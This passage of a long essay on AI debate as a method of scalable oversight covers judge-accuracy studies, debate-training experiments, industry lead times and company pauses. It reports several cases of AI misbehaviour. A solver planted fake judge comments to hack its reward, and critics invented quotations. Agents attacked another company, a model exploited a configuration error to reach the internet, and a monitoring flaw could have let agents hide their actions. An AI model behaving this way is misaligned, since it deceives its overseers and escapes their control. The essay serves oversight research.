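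Combining several people's verdicts worked better. Carro and colleagues grouped individual judgments into panels and gave confident judges' votes more weight. The panels' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards made almost no difference to the human panels' accuracy, which went from 63.0 per cent to 62.2 per cent.

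Confident judgments were also more likely to be right. Across the debate and panel conditions, 61.3 per cent of all judgments after the debate were right, compared with 75.0 per cent of those made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6 per cent of judgments met that threshold. A developer could use such a threshold to get fewer but more reliable answers, which might be enough if they don't need an answer to every question.

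The AI results were more mixed than the title suggests. Without any false beliefs added to their instructions, the models' accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. All the larger models ended up much more accurate than the human judges, probably because they had seen the relevant facts in training and so had less to learn from debate. When Carro and colleagues instructed half of the judges to hold false beliefs, accuracy rose from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8 to 60.9 per cent for GPT-4o, but hardly changed for the other large models. They also told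 these judges to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough, so the results may partly reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

Panels of AI judges helped only when their members differed. In panels of seven judges with different underlying models and assigned personalities, discussion after the debate raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. In panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. Requiring three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. A developer who replaces human judges with many copies of one model may therefore pay more and still get the same mistakes.

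Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that, when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues see a similar pattern among their AI judges. Debate made the smallest models less accurate and did not help Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because it was too close to the debaters in ability. Human judges do not fit this pattern neatly, since the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. The statements were also short factual claims that the researchers wrote themselves and did not have experts check, so the results may not carry over to long technical arguments.

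### Better verdicts and better answers

Debate can make a judge much more accurate and still leave them less accurate than someone who trusts a good model. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 cases in which two strong models gave different answers to an expert-level question and exactly one was right. The weak judges averaged 19.6 per cent alone and 49.2 per cent after a debate. But choosing between the two answers at random would have averaged 50 per cent, and the better model in each pair averaged 64.6 per cent without any judge. Debate may therefore have helped the judges only by narrowing the choice to two answers.

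Some results were better than the average. With GPT-4o-mini as judge on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, verdicts after debate were slightly more accurate than the better debater in both pairs of models, but only by about four questions each time.

Jiang and colleagues also let the two models work together to find the source of their disagreement and change their answers. The judges' accuracy rose to 62.1 per cent, still lower than the better model's accuracy alone. When the models agreed on an answer, GPT-4o-mini accepted it at least 99.5 per cent of the time, so this method depends almost entirely on the models being honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that they are, so their method has the same weakness as Lechner and colleagues' cooperating debaters.

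The programming experiment shows how a more accurate judge could still be useful. The larger Qwen model solved about 719 of the 976 problems. The published scores imply that its judge endorsed about 843 solutions after consultancies, of which about 158 were wrong, and about 771 after debates, of which about 85 were wrong. The share of endorsed solutions that were correct therefore rose from about 81 to 89 per cent, while the number of correct solutions endorsed barely changed. Someone who could not test the programs would have good reason to prefer the verdicts from debate.

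The proposer's solutions were the same in both conditions, so debate could not have improved them. It could only help the user decide which ones to trust. A rival with a stronger model might solve 900 of the problems without debate, or could add its own critic.

Improving the answers themselves would require training the proposer on the verdicts. Elasky and colleagues consider wrong endorsements the most harmful errors in such training, because they teach a model that bad reasoning earns a reward. Debate cut these errors by nearly half in the programming experiment, but about 85 wrong solutions would still have earned a reward, so reward hacking would remain possible.

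## Experiments that train models by debate

Training a model on a judge's verdicts is a much harder test of the judge than asking it to read a few arguments, because the model makes thousands of attempts to persuade the judge and learns from the ones that succeed. This training also gives the most direct evidence on whether debate can compete. If a debate-trained model answers questions worse than a model trained another way, the difference is part of the alignment tax, whereas better answers would mean that debate has improved the product.

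### Early attempts

In a 2023 update, Anthropic reported on whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. Training the debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain. They trained a small Llama model to argue about short stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, could not read. The model wrote two speeches at each turn, and training made it more likely to write the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during training. Training a consultant the same way had no clear effect.

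The debaters' replies to each other seem to have added little to the judges' accuracy. Judges were right 77 per cent of the time after debates, and 75 per cent of the time after reading two sets of speeches whose writers had never seen each other's arguments. Training changed how the models used evidence. By the end, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much of the story as at the start, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

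Arnesen and colleagues could not test whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate, because they assigned each debater a side. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, called for that test. He expected a competitive result to take as much investment as developers already put into training on human feedback.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Google DeepMind published such a test in August 2026. Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed the same throughout. On its own, the judge solved 66.7 per cent of the problems held back for testing. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

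The larger model played both solver and critic, with critiques limited to 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. The judge then decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. In the RLAIF baseline, the same judge read the solution without a critique. Another run used RLVR, which trains on the known answers, as the ceiling. The other runs used those answers only to measure accuracy.

| Source of the reward | Needs known answers | Peak accuracy | With further training |
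|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone (RLAIF) | No | 72.6% | Falls |
| AI judge after a critique (debate) | No | 74.7% | Holds |
| Known answers (RLVR) | Yes | 77.3% | Levels off |

Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent for the model trained on the judge alone, 74.7 per cent for the model trained by debate, and 77.3 per cent for the model trained on known answers. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points that a developer loses by having no answer key, or about 45 per cent of the loss.

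The 45 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only three runs of the baseline, four of debate and one with known answers. The published lower bound for debate's peak is 73.7 per cent, and at that value debate would recover only about 23 per cent of the gap. Even this bound is probably too high, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The change in accuracy after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued, even though the model's reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. Comparing the two peaks therefore favors the judge-only baseline, because a developer would need an answer key to know when to stop training, and a developer with an answer key would not need an AI judge.

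Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, giving a coefficient of 0.61. If the solver then learns to fool the judge into accepting 68 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones, the share of right verdicts falls only from 84 to 71 per cent, but the coefficient drops to 0.15. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily with the baseline method and remained stable for much longer with debate.

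The baseline model used crude tricks, inserting comments into its solutions and presenting them as remarks by the judge or by an opponent who did not exist. It did this in about 90 per cent of solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete, and in almost all of them by 60 per cent. Meanwhile the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. This is a small example of what Christiano feared, because behaviour that the overseer failed to recognise earned reward and became more common. The solver trained by debate did not develop these habits, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

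Other ways of protecting the judge did worse. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking than in the baseline. Making the solver number its steps lowered peak accuracy and did not stop the later decline.

### A weaker judge and a solver told to be wrong

In a second experiment, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it probably could not solve the problems itself. The solver fooled this weaker judge faster. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With that reply, accuracy came close to what debate had achieved with the stronger judge, which had gained nothing from the extra round.

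A developer can therefore make up for some of a judge's weakness by running more debate. The answers improved in these runs even though the debaters behaved badly. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the solver replied in capital letters.

Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. As training went on, it ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as before. It also came to ignore the instruction when trained without a critic, so the reward alone was enough to override it. Debate again raised peak accuracy and made the judge harder to fool.

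This is an easy test of whether debate can correct a model with bad aims. A model can easily abandon an instruction in a prompt when ignoring it brings more reward, whereas a model with a hidden goal might give correct answers during training to keep that goal. The experiment also did not test debaters who cooperate with each other. In a post about their results, Kenton and colleagues say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They plan to begin with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, so debate would serve more to keep a model honest than to reform a dishonest one.

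### What debate training costs

The benefits came with several costs:

- To keep training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, to a quarter of the baseline's.
- Roughly half of each batch trained the critic, which left half for the solver.
- The solver needed more steps to reach its peak.
- The two roles shared one set of weights and may have interfered with each other's learning. Separate weights would double the memory required.
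- The software became more complex and the training harder to run.

If the solver's progress were proportional to both the learning rate and its share of the batch, it would learn an eighth as fast as in the baseline. This is only a rough estimate, because training rarely scales so simply. A company in a close commercial race might reject an eightfold increase in the cost of this stage of training, but Leike considered even a tenfold tax acceptable for AI that does alignment research.

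The word limits are a less obvious drawback. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. According to the team's post, accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that fools the judge unless developers restrict the players, and Carro and colleagues call preventing such exploitation an open challenge. A limit of 150 words solved the problem here but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error, so on harder material developers might have to risk letting the critic deceive the judge in order to give it enough room to make its case.

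After training, Kenton and colleagues use only the solver's first answer, so debate adds no computation at that stage. For a model that answers millions of questions, even a large amount of extra computation during training could be small compared with the total used to answer them.

### Better answers from worse verdicts

A critic that fools the judge can still help the solver. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe as similar to their own. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters served as both solver and critic, and the weaker Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. During debate training, the solver became more accurate on new mathematics problems. Its final accuracy was between that of a solver trained using the judge alone and that of one trained on known answers.

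Meanwhile the judge got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions because the critic had learned to condemn everything in strong language. In a longer version of the debate, the critic would agree with a solution and then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

The solver could still learn because the training algorithm compares several solutions to the same problem and favours those that earn more. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of the correct ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.60, and correct solutions average 0.30 more than that. If a harsh critic reduces the two acceptance rates to 30 and 5 per cent, the judge rejects most correct solutions, but the average reward also drops, to 0.175, and correct solutions still average 0.125 more. The training signal is weaker but still favours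 correct solutions. Gould and colleagues (2026), of the research group Arcadia Alignment, make the same point in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, writing that the judge only has to be informative on average for the answers to improve.

This probably also explains why accuracy collapsed in Google DeepMind's experiment when critics had no word limit. If the critic wins almost every time, right and wrong solutions earn nearly the same reward, and any remaining difference may depend on style.

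So debate can work as a way of training even if it fails as a way of reaching verdicts. That may be enough for a developer who wants only a better solver, but the developer could no longer use the same debates to check the solver's work, as the safety case of Buhl and colleagues requires. For example, if the judge accepts only 30 per cent of correct papers, and a paper must pass five independent debates, about one correct paper in 400 gets through. The training result also depends on the judge's mistakes being spread fairly evenly. If a harmful kind of answer won more often than honest answers, training would favour it however often the judge was right about everything else.

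Wells and colleagues reported results from a single random seed and put more work into the debate prompts than into the comparison prompts. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, the methods gave similar accuracy, probably because that judge was already nearly perfect. Kenton and colleagues add that the problems were too easy for the Qwen model, and they think this is why the team weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. The experiment shows that verdicts can get better while answers get worse, or the reverse, but it is little evidence of how often this happens.

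### Whether the critic needs training

Half of each batch in the Google DeepMind experiment went to the critic, so a developer could save a lot of compute by keeping the critic fixed. Arcadia Alignment tested this without training any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, at a cost of about $500. The team then calculated what would happen if each side could write several versions and use the one that did best with the judge. Choosing the best of ten, for example, approximates training a model to do well with that judge.

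The 28 questions came from programming contests, grid puzzles and mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When the solver chose solutions to please the judge alone, its accuracy fell on the programs and proofs but rose by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding a critic countered the decline, but letting it choose its most damaging critique made almost no further difference to accuracy.

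A follow-up comment on the post suggests that extra critiques help by making the judge's scores less noisy. Averaging the scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while selecting the harshest critique had little effect except on programs with replies included. If this carries over to training, a developer could take several critiques from an existing model and use the whole batch to train the solver.

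Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, debate with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline, and they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. The two findings may be compatible. Choosing among 50 existing solutions gives a solver no chance to develop new tricks, whereas thousands of training steps would let it find whatever a fixed critic tends to miss. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation and adds that its sample was too small to detect modest gains from a better critic.

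One of its examples shows that a critic can win with bad reasoning. A program was meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a star with two arms of one step each, the program's formula gives 6. The winning critique gave the right answer as 4, and the judge's estimate of the chance that the program was correct fell to zero. The answer is actually 5, because the walk takes one step to the first tip, one step back and an average of three more to reach the other tip. The judge was right that the program was wrong, but had accepted a mistaken calculation.

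Arcadia Alignment also tested whether debate was a better use of computing than longer reasoning, by letting solvers without a critic reason at up to the length of the longest debates. Debate still gave more accurate answers on the programs and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on the proofs. On some tasks, then, a rival that used the same computing to let its model think for longer would get better results.

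Kenton and colleagues found that the judge may limit the critic more than the critic's own ability does. They trained a critic with access to the true answers, either to say whether a solution was correct or to persuade the judge of the truth. It learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well but learned to persuade the judge only slowly. A critic can therefore have trouble convincing the judge even when it is better than the judge at spotting mistakes, which Elasky and colleagues propose as a condition for debate to help.

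### An attempt at prover-estimator debate

The experiments so far used short exchanges about a single solution. Arguments with hidden flaws may need a more elaborate protocol, such as prover-estimator debate, in which a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator judges how likely each is to be true. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to debate this way on questions about long stories. The models did not become more truthful. They exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information.

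Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. Their set-up makes that hard to establish. Both debaters began as a Llama model with only one billion parameters, and before training the estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator directly on labels from a stronger model, whereas in the theory it learns by playing the game. The experiment is a warning that a proof about equilibria does not guarantee successful training, but it provides little evidence about how a model capable of following the rules would do.

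### Competing with an answer key

Training by debate did better than training with an AI judge alone, but worse than training on known answers. Debate's ability to compete with other projects therefore depends largely on whether those projects have known answers to check against.

Competition mathematics problems have known answers, and a developer who used debate instead of training on those answers would pay more for a weaker model. However, models trained on known answers generalised less well. Their reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, and the gap grew when Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the data. A rival developer who trains on known answers therefore needs a large supply of problems that have them. Even so, the model trained on known answers was the most accurate on new problems in the main experiment.

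Many tasks have no answer key. Kenton and colleagues mention summarising long documents, open-ended research and weighing conflicting values. A rival developer would also have to rely on a fallible judge for these tasks, so the fairer comparison is with the baseline that debate beat. If debate also beat that baseline on these tasks, using it would make a developer more competitive, as Ngo suggested it might. For many other tasks, an answer key covers only part of what matters. Tests can check whether a program works, for example, but not whether it is easy to maintain. A developer could use answer keys where they exist and debate for everything else. If work without answer keys made up a fifth of training costs, and debate doubled the cost of that work, the total cost would rise by 20 per cent.

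Rivals also have options besides the baseline. Kenton and colleagues deliberately made their judge weaker than the solver, to imitate people overseeing a more capable system, but a rival could use the strongest judge it has. They suspect that enough training would expose flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent, though they tested only weak ones. A rival could also train a critic to help instead of attack. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a critic that is rewarded when its criticism is valid and specific and the model uses it to revise its answer. The critic and the model take turns training. Kenton and colleagues did not compare debate with any such method.

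The largest gap in the evidence is that all the main training results come from mathematics. On subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a weak one that sounds good, so debate could train a model to be persuasive rather than correct. Mathematics may also have put debate at a disadvantage, because the judge had to rule on the final answer. A flaw in the reasoning does not prove that the answer is wrong, so the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself. A critic could be more useful on a task where one serious flaw is enough to reject the work.

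To test debate on tasks without known answers, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with small models and using a much stronger judge, kept out of the training, as a substitute for the truth. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weak judge but miss those that fool both, which may be common. Arnesen and colleagues found that debaters' success with the judge they had trained against had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with GPT-4o, and take this as a sign that the debaters had learned to argue well in general. Their experiment used stories with known answers, so they could check that judges also became more accurate. On tasks without known answers, a second judge's agreement could equally mean that both judges have the same weakness.

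## How far ahead leading AI projects are, and whether they would wait

A developer that slows down to use debate can lose more time without being overtaken if its rivals are far behind. In 2020, Cohen and Christiano made opposite predictions about how far behind rivals would be. The release dates and test scores of AI models since then are a partial test of those predictions.

### What Cohen and Christiano predicted

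Cohen named DeepMind, OpenAI, the USA and China as the leading projects and thought the next best was probably far behind. He expected that for "at least a few months, and maybe more than a year", only the top one or two teams would have artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant AI powerful enough to kill everyone if let loose. He thought that during that time nobody else would have anything more valuable than a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do simple tasks for small sums.

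Christiano predicted that before anyone had an AGI that could beat people in a fistfight, "tons of people" would have systems far more valuable than that AGI would be as a worker. Another commenter thought the machine learning behind Google Search was already that valuable.

Cohen then said that by "valuable" he had meant "better at killing", and he later limited this to killing that has to be concealed because somebody would punish the AI or its operator if they knew. He agreed that adapting a language model to incite violence while keeping plausible deniability would count. But he guessed that when the leading team reached AGI, many unskilled workers would still be better at this than other teams' language models. He also became less confident in his forecast and suggested making separate research plans for the two possibilities.

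After the correction, the two forecasts are about different things, and both could come true. Christiano's has held up well so far, since many companies now sell models that can write working software, and anyone can download others that are nearly as good. Cohen's concerns what happens once someone has an AGI that could kill everyone. No project is publicly known to have one, so the available evidence can only show how long leads have lasted between less capable systems.

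### How long rivals take to catch up

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model scores highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. After that, up to June 2026, seventeen models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks each.

A model's time at the top can be much shorter than its company's lead, because companies often beat their own records. The lead lasts until another company releases a model that matches that model's score. The table gives both durations for four record-setting models, calculated from Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

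| Record-setting model | Score | First match from another company | Score | Model's time at the top | Company's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI, 17 December 2024) | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind, 25 March 2025) | 144.9 | 98 days | 98 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 7 August 2025) | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 18 November 2025) | 153.4 | 61 days | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google DeepMind, 18 November 2025) | 153.4 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 11 December 2025) | 153.8 | 23 days | 23 days |
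| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI, 5 March 2026) | 157.9 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 28 May 2026) | 158.3 | 49 days | 84 days |

In the first case, no OpenAI model beat o1 before Gemini 2.5 Pro did, so the two measures agree. In the second, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro ended GPT-5's time at the top after 61 days by scoring half a point more, but Google DeepMind took another 42 days to pass GPT-5's score.

These leads are less certain than the exact dates suggest. Epoch AI counts any increase in score as a change of leader, even when it is smaller than the margin of error. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 after only 69 days. The plausible range for GPT-5's score also overlaps with that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a month earlier. On the other hand, a newer model can end a measured lead by scoring slightly higher while the older model is still better at many tasks.

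Debate passes Hubinger's training test if a developer can use it without losing its whole lead. If that lead is about 100 days, debate must delay the developer by less than that. Suppose the final stage of training normally takes 30 days. If debate doubles this, the developer loses 30 days and is still ahead. If debate makes the stage eight times as long, which was the rough upper estimate for Google DeepMind's set-up, the developer loses 210 days and falls behind. It could shorten the delay by buying more computers.

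### Models that anyone can download

Cohen's forecast allowed for two leading teams, so their lead over everyone else matters more than the gap between them. One measure of that lead is how far open-weight models lag behind. Developers of these models publish the parameters so that anyone can run and modify them.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gain would take about seven months. The lag was probably only four months because the top score had been rising faster than usual. It rose by about 8 points in the five months between the releases of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro.

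Other measurements give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

Skill at hacking is closer to what Cohen had in mind than a general score is. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates how far open models trail closed ones in this skill. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. Another test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2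 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. These results put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match them. Epoch AI separately placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking tests. OpenAI made its own jump in the same month, so Anthropic did not have a seven-month lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding that by October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

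The top developers seem to be several months ahead of models that anyone can download, as Cohen expected, but those models are far from harmless. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Few unskilled workers could do that. Breaking into a browser is very different from killing people in secret, but this finding suggests that dangerous abilities spread gradually and that other projects will become dangerous before the leader reaches AGI.

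### What release dates leave out

All these measurements date a model from its release, which may come long after it finished training. Suppose the leader keeps a model private for 120 days, its rival keeps a matching one private for 30, and the releases are 100 days apart. The leader then had the ability 190 days before its rival. If the rival kept its model private longer than the leader did, the real lead would be shorter than 100 days.

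This hidden part may be growing. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies can no longer safely release their strongest internal models. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although it would need an impractical amount of computing. A developer with such a model could have a large lead in dangerous abilities that doesn't show up in any public table. Its rivals could have such models too, so outsiders can't tell who is ahead.

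The same lead in days could also become a bigger advantage if AI progress speeds up. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, warns that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress by an unknown amount. If progress became four times as fast, a 100-day lead would be as big an advantage as a 400-day lead at the old pace. Cohen's long lead is therefore still possible, even though recent leads have been short.

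### What developers have given up so far

A lead improves safety only if the developer is willing to lose it by waiting. Since the start of 2026, companies have made several decisions relevant to their willingness to wait, though none was about whether to train with debate.

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Christiano feared. A company that will wait only when it is well ahead is least likely to wait when several companies are approaching dangerous capabilities together.

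OpenAI paused some of its work after its own systems got out of control. In July, agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October after blocking internet access and strengthening its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not reliably stay within the limits its users set.

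Anthropic's next delay came in November, without an accident beforehand. It postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and closer alignment with human values before it began. It moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, which makes up for some of the lost time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

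Six weeks is about two fifths of the 103-day lead that OpenAI had with GPT-5. Developers have therefore been willing to wait weeks for safety, even with close rivals, but none is known to have waited six months.

Almost all of these decisions delayed the product without making it worse. In Leike's terms, the companies accepted a delay, while debate might also reduce performance. OpenAI came closest to accepting a weaker product when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because its customers had to keep using an older model. But Astra had failed its tests. A developer would find it harder to give up a model that seemed to work well in favor of a debate-trained one with a better safety case.

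The companies' motives are also hard to separate. After its agents attacked another company, OpenAI had legal and commercial reasons to pause as well as safety concerns. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after raising $81.3 billion in a stock market flotation, so it could afford to wait more easily than a company short of money.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development and for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. They included OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed.

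AI companies found it easier to agree on safety than to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that any leading company could slow its own work at any time. They list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to slowing down together. OpenAI did postpone its stock market flotation while it continued its safety work. The employees had written in their July statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

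On 29 September leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. They met officials on 3 December to set deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company was to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of its models by the end of December, and a committee of its board was to review whether it was complying by the end of January. The accord might make cheating or carelessness easier to notice, but it does little to protect a company that chooses to go slower, because none of these commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models.

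Amodei asked for binding rules in a second essay on 30 November. According to Axios, the rules would require risk assessments, audits, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or a release. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

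David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use the rules to shut out smaller competitors. He argued that a large laboratory can afford the fixed cost of an audit, while a business with many small custom models can't. If Sacks is right, large companies' support for such rules is weaker evidence of how much they would sacrifice, because the rules would burden their competitors more. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new law had passed.

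### How agreed pacing would change the case for debate

If a rule delays every company equally, each can use the time for safety work without losing ground to the others. Suppose debate adds 60 days to the development of a model, and the law already requires a 75-day pause before the company can use that model to build the next one. If the company can do the extra training during the pause, debate causes no further delay. If debate adds 120 days instead, the company falls behind by only 45 days.

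The benefit would be smaller if the extra training changed the model so much that auditors had to test it again. Amodei's proposed pause also applies to using a model for further development. Rivals might still be able to sell their new models during the pause, so a company that spent it on debate training could lose customers without falling behind in research. If debate made the finished model worse, a shared delay would not make up for that. Limits on model capabilities would help more, because a company that lost some performance to debate might still reach the limit.

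An agreement also has to include the projects that would otherwise catch up. Suppose the companies that sign are seven months ahead of those that don't, and then halve their speed while the others don't slow down. The outsiders gain half a month of progress every month and catch up after 14 months. If the lead were four months, they would catch up after eight. They might take longer if they depend on copying the leaders' work. Until then, the signatories could use an uncompetitive form of debate to study the safety of stronger systems, but they would need a new agreement or a good defence by the time the outsiders caught up.

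Pacing helps much less with Christiano's main concern, which was whether an overseer can keep up with its own system. If a judge can't follow a model's arguments, a 90-day delay helps only if developers use it to improve the judge, the debate or the monitoring around them. Monitoring is one area that needs work. The Straits Times reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

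Altman and Brockman's proposal addresses this concern more directly, since it would limit how far AI can get ahead of the people supervising it. Christiano had doubted that holding a system back could be stable. One reason for doubt is competition, because a company that limits its own model gives rivals a chance to overtake it. A shared limit would remove that reason, but a model that hid its abilities could still appear to be within the limit when it was already too strong for its judge.

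## When a protocol that may not work is worth testing

A developer that slows down has more time for safety work and could spend some of that time trying debate before anyone knows whether it works. Cohen thought this was reasonable. He had heard people worry that human judges couldn't evaluate arguments far above their own level. He didn't know whether they were right, but he thought a confused judge would not cause a catastrophe. If running a debate is not itself dangerous, developers can "try it out and tinker with evaluation protocols until it works", or give up if it never does.

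Christiano replied that research at this stage is meant to find out which approaches to alignment are plausible. For that purpose, whether an approach would work matters as much as whether it is safe. Cohen agreed that a better understanding of the options is always worth something, but he doubted that arguments and small experiments would ever make people so pessimistic about a harmless method that they would not even try it. If people would try debate anyway, finding out in advance whether it works would not change their decision.

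Cohen was thinking about whether to run debates once powerful AI exists, while Christiano was thinking about what researchers should work on until then. Early evidence against debate could lead researchers to put years of work into another method instead, even if somebody still tried debate in the end.

Tinkering also requires a way to tell whether the protocol is working. A judge who can't follow the arguments may feel sure of a wrong verdict, so developers would have to tinker mostly on questions with known answers and hope that the results carry over to other questions.

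### What a test is worth

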